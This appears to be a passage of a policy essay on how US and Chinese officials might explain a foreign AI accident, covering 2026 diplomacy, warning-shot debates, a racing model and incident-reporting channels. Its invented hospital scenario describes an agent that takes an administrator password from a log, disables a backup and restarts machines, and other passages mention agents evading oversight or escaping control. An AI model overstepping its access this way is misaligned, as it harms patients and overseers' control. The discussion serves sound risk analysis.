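On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an article arguing that AI companies should slow development of the most advanced models because of the risks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei also said that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Two days later a Reuters journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry to comment.

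The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The English makes him sound dismissive of the dangers of AI. His Chinese words, given in Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), were closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The journalist had mentioned two threats, advanced AI and China, and Guo may have been objecting mainly to the description of China as a threat.

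Xinhua's Chinese report gave readers little indication of this. Its headline referred to "AI threat narratives", and its summary of the question named Altman and Musk but left out Amodei and his remark about China.

The next day Bloomberg asked Guo to explain further and to say how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. He did not discuss biological weapons, but he said much more about loss of control. AI was developing rapidly, he said, and governments had to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

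On 14 September, the same day as Guo's first reply, Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control, according to the Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The first version, published in September 2024, had already said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

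In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, Chinese regulators issued guidelines that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Straits Times reported that the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. China had therefore officially accepted a general explanation of how AI might fail before a large American failure needed explaining.

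Chinese officials still described American AI as a threat when the subject was national security. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. This is consistent with the framework, because a government can worry both that a rival will use AI as a weapon and that nobody can control it.

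Politicians and journalists in China and the United States suspected that the proposed slowdown would help the other side. Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic. According to Guancha, President Trump said there was a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. These accusations contradict each other about who would benefit, and neither is evidence about whether the risks are real.

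Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, gave a different reason why the American warnings might not yet apply to China. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worried American companies, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". This is an unusual relevance defence because it accepts that the danger comes from the technology and questions only whether China has reached it. The defence lasts only until Chinese companies catch up, whereas the RBMK's graphite would always distinguish it from a light-water reactor. Kimi K3's behaviour suggests that Chinese models already have a milder form of the problem.

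Some others in China were more concerned than Xu. Thorbecke cites a recent paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". She also notes that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, so if agents are inherently riskier, China should expect incidents of its own.

When Trump and President Xi Jinping met later that month, their governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. As with the convention on reporting nuclear accidents, neither government had to admit that its technology was unsafe. But the channel will work only if both sides use it. In 2023, Beijing declined a crisis-line call from the Pentagon about a Chinese balloon over the United States.

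## Would a foreign AI disaster be read as the rival's recklessness?

American and Chinese officials have not yet had to explain an AI accident that killed many people in the other country. If one happens, they will have explanations ready that attribute it to something specific to that country, because people in both countries already claim several differences between the two when they argue about trade and security.

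### How different are American and Chinese AI?

The easiest difference for officials to cite is whether a company publishes its models' weights. After an accident with a Chinese open-weight model, an American official could say that anyone was able to download it and remove its safeguards. A Chinese official could respond to an accident with a closed American model by agreeing with Wei that closed models are not inherently safer.

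Openness affects risk because once other people have copies of a model, the company cannot withdraw it or monitor how they use it. But openness does not neatly divide the two countries, since the American company Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models. Publishing the weights also does not change how a model behaves, so openness rarely explains why an agent did something dangerous.

Foreign AI models also cross borders more easily than foreign reactors. Britain had no RBMK reactors in 1986, but Chinese models made up 41 per cent of recent downloads from Hugging Face, according to figures quoted by Chen and colleagues. Six of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, were Chinese. If an American official correctly said that a Chinese model had a fault American models lacked, that would not reassure an American hospital using the Chinese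 model.

Chinese officials could claim that their country has better rules. In September 2026 the foreign ministry said that China was improving its laws and ethical rules to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", Xinhua reported. That month President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But better rules are relevant to an accident only if they would have caught the fault that caused it. For example, a government can test every model for knowledge of biological weapons and still not learn how an agent behaves when left unsupervised overnight.

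American officials could blame a Chinese accident on a political system in which engineers are afraid to report bad news. Chinese officials could blame an American one on the pursuit of profit, as Soviet newspapers did after Three Mile Island. Either explanation might be partly right, but companies in both countries also hurry because they are racing each other. State control may affect what outsiders learn after an accident more than it affects whether the accident happens.

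A claim about the company responsible is often easier to support, because investigators can look for warnings that its managers ignored. But the conduct of one company is weak evidence about a country, as the difference between TEPCO and Tohoku Electric in 2011 showed. A Chinese official who blamed an American laboratory for ignoring a warning would still have to show that Chinese laboratories act on such warnings.

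The most important claim is that one country's developers train their models to behave safely and the other's do not. Such a difference could directly explain an agent's behaviour, but the two countries' methods have a lot in common. Most large language models in both are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers train them to predict text and then reward them for good answers and completed tasks. If the American accusations of distillation are true, some Chinese models have even more in common with American ones.

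*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of Chinese and American people, and found that American values persisted in Chinese models. The study measured opinions on subjects such as abortion rather than actions on a computer network, but the result suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to what it has learned. Similar methods can still give different results, and a laboratory that works harder on safety may well produce a safer agent, but only testing the agents can show whether it has.

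### An invented disaster

Suppose a laboratory in one of the two countries sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks, and 40 hospitals there use it. One night the hospitals tell it to install an urgent security update on every machine by six in the morning. A backup program wrongly flags the update as a fault and keeps restoring the old software. The agent finds an administrator's password in a log file, turns off the backup program and restarts all the machines.

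The update is incompatible with the hospitals' medical software, and there is no backup to restore. For 19 hours the hospitals have no medication records, test results or bedside alarms, and 31 patients die.

Investigators later find that the laboratory had trained the agent mainly by rewarding it for finishing tasks. They also find that two months earlier the agent had turned off a backup during a test, and the laboratory had retrained it and released it on schedule because a competitor was about to launch a similar product. The hospitals had switched off a setting that made the agent ask a person before changing anything at night. The government had required tests for hacking and weapons knowledge, but not for network maintenance.

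The public might not hear any of this for weeks. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines a similar case in which an AI kills several thousand intensive-care patients to minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

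Once the facts were known, an official in the other country could give this local explanation:

> A laboratory saw its agent turn off a backup and released the agent anyway to beat a competitor. Its government did not test the agent for this work, and the hospitals let the agent change their networks at night with nobody watching. Our laboratories do not release products with known faults, and our hospitals keep a person in charge.

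A scientist in the same country could use the same facts to give a general one:

> Developers everywhere reward agents for finishing tasks, so agents learn to get around whatever blocks them. The laboratory's retraining made this behavior rarer but did not stop it. Hospitals everywhere switch off alerts that wake their staff, and no government tests agents for this kind of work.

The official and the scientist agree about everything that happened in the 40 hospitals but disagree about the laboratories and hospitals in their own country. The accident investigators had no reason to visit those, so even a perfect report on the accident could not settle the argument.

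Developers and regulators in the second country could use all four of Downer's defences. In the interpretive defence, they would say that the safety tests had not failed because they were never meant to cover hospital networks, although the developers and regulators themselves had decided what to test. In the relevance defence, they would say that their own agents were made by different companies under different laws. That would be true, but those differences might have nothing to do with the cause.

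In the compliance defence, they would say the hospitals had ignored the manual by switching off the approvals. A company that sells an agent to save staff time should expect customers to switch them off. In the redemption defence, they would admit that their own agents had sometimes turned off backups too, but say they had now retrained those agents.

The redemption defence may be weaker for AI than for reactors. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component and could trace the fire to its probable source, a worn silver-plated wire near a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour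 becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the development of more advanced AI, draw a slightly too sharp contrast between reactors and AI. Researchers can learn something about why a model misbehaves from its training and its written reasoning, but nobody can yet inspect a retrained model the way an engineer can inspect a new control rod.

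### What evidence would settle it?

Investigators could repeat the agent's accident, which nobody could do with a reactor's. They could build a copy of a hospital network, give the agent the same instructions on 1,000 simulated nights and count how often it turned off the backup. Then they could test the second country's agents in the same network.

Suppose the original agent turns off the backup on 40 nights. If the other agents do it on 35, the claim of difference is wrong. If they never do it, the claim has real support, but 1,000 nights is not enough to call them safe. Zero failures in 1,000 nights is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000. At that upper rate, hospitals using these agents for a total of 100,000 nights a year could still have about 300 such failures annually.

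Investigators would need about 300,000 nights without a failure to show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below one in 100,000. They could not observe that many accident-free years of reactor operation, but they could run many copies of an agent at once, so simulating 300,000 nights would be expensive but possible. The result would be reliable only if the agent behaved in the simulation as it would in a hospital, and an agent that recognised the test might be more careful or more reckless.

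Other evidence would help to decide between the explanations.

| Evidence | Supports the local explanation | Supports the general explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | The laboratory rewarded speed more than others did | Other laboratories used similar rewards |
| Earlier faults | Other laboratories delayed release after finding such faults | They also retrained their agents and released them on time |
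| Hospital settings | Hospitals in the second country require approval at night | Many of them have switched it off too |
| Government tests | The second country's tests would have found the fault | They would have missed it as well |

The answers might be mixed. The agents could be equally reckless even though the second country's hospitals did keep a person in charge. An official there could then truthfully say that such an accident was unlikely in those hospitals, but should still worry about banks or power stations that used the same agents without supervision.

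### Reasons to expect a local explanation

Officials would probably give the local explanation first, because it would not require them to examine anything at home. They would also have more to gain from it than British officials did from blaming the RBMK. A hospital that stopped using a disgraced agent might buy one from the officials' own country, whereas Britain and the Soviet Union were not competing to sell reactors to the same customers. If people accepted the general explanation, laboratories in the officials' country could also lose customers and face new restrictions.

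National prestige is also at stake. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, only 22 per cent said it was not too important, or not at all important, for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Governments already accusing each other of theft could easily add an accusation of carelessness. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that such accusations continued while the two governments discussed how to warn each other of incidents.

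Secrecy would make the problem worse. The government of the country where the accident happened might withhold the agent's logs because they would reveal how the model worked and how to break into a hospital. Foreigners would then have to guess the cause, and would probably choose one that fitted what they already thought of the country.

If the agent had disabled hospitals across the border instead, people there might not think it was an accident. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for intentional escalation. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue* says the same of malfunctioning AI systems. The dispute would then be about whether the other country had meant to attack, and few people would ask whether their own agents could fail in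 the same way.

A local explanation could also make the next accident more likely. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy an extremely powerful AI. Whoever deploys first wins a prize worth V if the AI is safe, and the other gets nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer damage D. Deploying costs I. A player who thinks its own AI has a chance p of being safe, and its rival's a chance q, will deploy as soon as the prize is worth more than

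V* = (I − D × (p − q)) ÷ p

If a player thinks both AIs are equally safe, p − q is zero and D drops out of the formula. The player would suffer the damage whoever caused it, so the danger gives it no reason to wait. If the player thinks its own AI is safer, the danger gives it a reason to hurry, because finishing first seems to protect everyone. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap".

Some made-up numbers show how an accident in the rival's country could change the player's decision. Let I be 10 and D be 20.

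| What the player believes | Chance its own AI is safe | Chance the rival's AI is safe | Prize at which it deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 80% | 80% | 12.5 |
| After a local explanation | 80% | 50% | 5 |
| After a general explanation | 50% | 50% | 20 |

With a local explanation, a disaster abroad makes the player willing to deploy for a much smaller prize. With a general explanation, the player waits for a larger prize, but still deploys too soon. By Tan's formula, if the two players' interests are added together, neither should deploy until the prize is worth 60. Tan therefore predicts that smaller disasters will not deter anyone from racing.

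This depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Tan proposes sharing the prize, and cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides cooperate if the harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of being first, though that model describes players who have not yet begun to race.

### Reasons to expect a general explanation

Officials would find a foreign AI accident harder to disown than Western officials found Chernobyl, because AI developers have spent years warning people about their own products. After a Chinese accident, journalists would ask American companies whether they had predicted this kind of accident. After the incidents of 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government could easily claim that only the other's AI agents get out of control.

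Scientists in the two countries know each other better than reactor designers did in 1986. The Brookings Institution, an American research institute, and Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman said that these talks were a matter "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Experts from both countries have also contributed to joint work, such as the international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It was published in January 2025, and its advisory panel included a Chinese representative. Such a report gives scientists an agreed description of the risks before anyone needs to assign blame, though governments can still ignore it.

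Ordinary people may also favour a general explanation. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies in which 3,724 participants read about mistakes made by AI systems or human officials, for example in paying benefits. One AI's failure lowered participants' expectations of other AIs more than one person's failure lowered their expectations of other people. The researchers found that this was because participants saw AI systems as more alike than humans. A government that disowned a foreign AI would be trying to change this belief by persuading people that its own AI was different.

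Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found something similar with moral judgements. They told Americans about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. When the assistant was a chatbot, people rated chatbots in general as more likely to act immorally, at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.74 when the chatbot had done nothing wrong. In a second experiment, which named the assistant Ezal, people who read that it was an AI thought worse of all AIs, but people who read that it was human did not think worse of all humans.

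Neither group of researchers told participants which country the AI came from, and nationality could make a difference. *One Schema, Two Verdicts* (Cheng, 2026) found that people felt less positive about a foreign AI after reading about technological threats to their country. Cheng also labelled the same AI as domestic, as a rival power's or as an international open-source project, and concluded that people judge AI partly by the country it represents. But *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that an AI was equally persuasive whether people thought it was Chinese or American.

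No published survey or experiment seems to have measured whom people blame for a foreign AI accident. The closest studies leave out either the foreign country or the accident. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024) found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed their own authorities less for administrative errors when an AI made or helped make the decision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money, and they blamed the AI more than the user. If people blame the AI more than the humans involved, they may care less about those humans' nationality, but nobody has tested this.

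Researchers could test this with a simple experiment. They could give everyone the same report of the hospital accident, but tell some participants that the agent came from their own country, others that it came from an ally, and others that it came from a rival. They could then ask how likely agents from the participants' own country were to do the same.

### The debate about warning shots

People who worry about AI often speak of "warning shots", accidents bad enough to alarm governments but small enough for humanity to survive. They mostly ask whether governments would respond to one. If the accident happened abroad, it would also matter whether a government thought the warning applied to its own country.

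Soares (2022) based his scepticism in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* on the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2021 he had advised people to treat the pandemic as practice for AI by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought a ban should be far easier to achieve than restrictions on AI, because few researchers wanted to do the work and no large industry depended on it. Governments kept funding the research. He argued that anyone who expects them to behave better after an AI accident has to explain why sensible advisers will have more influence by then.

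Several people replied that a single failure could not prove that much. One listed threats that governments had responded to strongly, including the September 11 attacks, the year 2000 computer bug and asteroids. A British reader had found it easy to influence pandemic policy. Another reader pointed out that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing. Soares's defenders answered that controlling AI was harder than anything governments had managed before, so ordinary competence would not be enough.

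Later events have somewhat weakened Soares's example. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky still described gain-of-function research as largely unrestricted around the world, but acknowledged that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The reader's suggestion about companies also seems more plausible now, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But both had warned about AI for years, so the attack may not have been the reason.

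Another reason for doubt, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that people tend to use a disaster to get what they already want. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, they suggest, AI companies might say that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands and that they had to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Their historical example is the American response to the September 11 attacks. The attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan, but some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to justify doing so. An official who already wanted to ban Chinese models could use a Chinese accident in the same way.

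A government could also respond to an alarming event abroad by speeding up. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik as a warning shot that changed American institutions. But the Americans responded to Sputnik by spending more on rockets and science, because a rival's success had alarmed them. An AI accident that showed how capable a rival's agents had become might have the same effect.

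*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) argues that an event would bring about effective restrictions only if it came in time, was sudden, shocking and unexpected, and led people to blame AI and turn against its development. A workable policy would also have to be ready. The post predicts that if an adversary of the United States were behind a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the adversary "will absorb the backlash" instead of the technology. This is the closest the post comes to discussing foreign disasters, but the example is a deliberate attack. After an accident there would be no enemy to punish, so blaming the foreign country instead of the technology would be less persuasive.

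The hospital accident would meet some of these conditions, because it would be sudden and shocking and the logs would show that an AI had caused it. But it would probably not convince AI researchers who were waiting for proof that a model was trying to escape human control. According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an adequate warning would be a model caught subverting security measures in a way that could only be an attempt to escape. Defenders of the hospital agent could point out that it was doing the job it had been given, even if it did so recklessly.

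*Warning shots*, a newsletter post written after the attack on Hugging Face, is more hopeful. It argues that governments may act without a catastrophe, because AI threatens politicians' own lives, unlike most dangers they neglect, and because the United States and the Soviet Union took nuclear weapons seriously as soon as they understood them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since the two governments said they wanted disarmament but never agreed on the details, and built thousands of weapons in the meantime.

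*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that clumsy early failures have become more likely than older theories assumed, because companies keep retraining and replacing their models. A model that expects its successor to have different goals might act before it can succeed. The post concludes that people should prepare especially for ambiguous warnings. The sceptics agree with this more than their titles suggest. Elmore thinks a warning shot works only on people who already know what it would mean, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments have to prepare for one in advance. All of them would presumably want officials to decide before a foreign accident what evidence would make them worry about their own AI.

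### Making the claims checkable

To check a claim that the foreign model differs from domestic ones, investigators would need the agent's logs, including its written reasoning, to reconstruct the accident. They would also need a way to run the model so they could repeat the accident, and they would have to put domestic models through the same test.

If the agent was an open-weight model, foreigners could run it without permission. Even an American official who blamed the accident on the model's openness could use that access to test the claim. Foreigners would need the company's permission to run a closed model, and a company that had accused foreigners of copying its models would be reluctant to give it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists both open models and China's access to American models among the questions the two governments have to settle.

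The governments could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing on a test instead of exchanging models. Each would build the same simulated hospital, run its own agents in it and publish how often they failed. Either could cheat, but independent experts could watch the tests without taking copies of the models' weights. An agreed form for incident reports would also help if it required the same facts every time, such as the agent's instructions, the safeguards in use and any similar faults the developer had seen before.

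Existing commitments provide much less than this. Besides the channel for reporting incidents, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks, but they use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This might help if one side mistook an accident for an attack.

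The hospital accident might not lead to a report. Lim and Kok describe the proposal as covering incidents that threaten national security, and a government might decide that 31 deaths in its own hospitals did not. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government could also send a prompt warning without explaining the cause. After Chernobyl, foreign engineers did not learn what had happened inside the reactor until the meeting in Vienna.

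The talks may be more useful than the channel. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both sides used the same tests, officials could compare their models before an accident gave them a reason to prefer one answer. The Chinese scholar who warned about malfunctioning systems also proposed exercises in which both countries work through an imaginary incident, and the first could involve the hospitals.

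Earlier talks did not last. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Brookings, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats and political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that this channel ended with the change of American president. The one concrete result that year was a statement by both presidents that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the governments then held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years, while the number of incidents grew.
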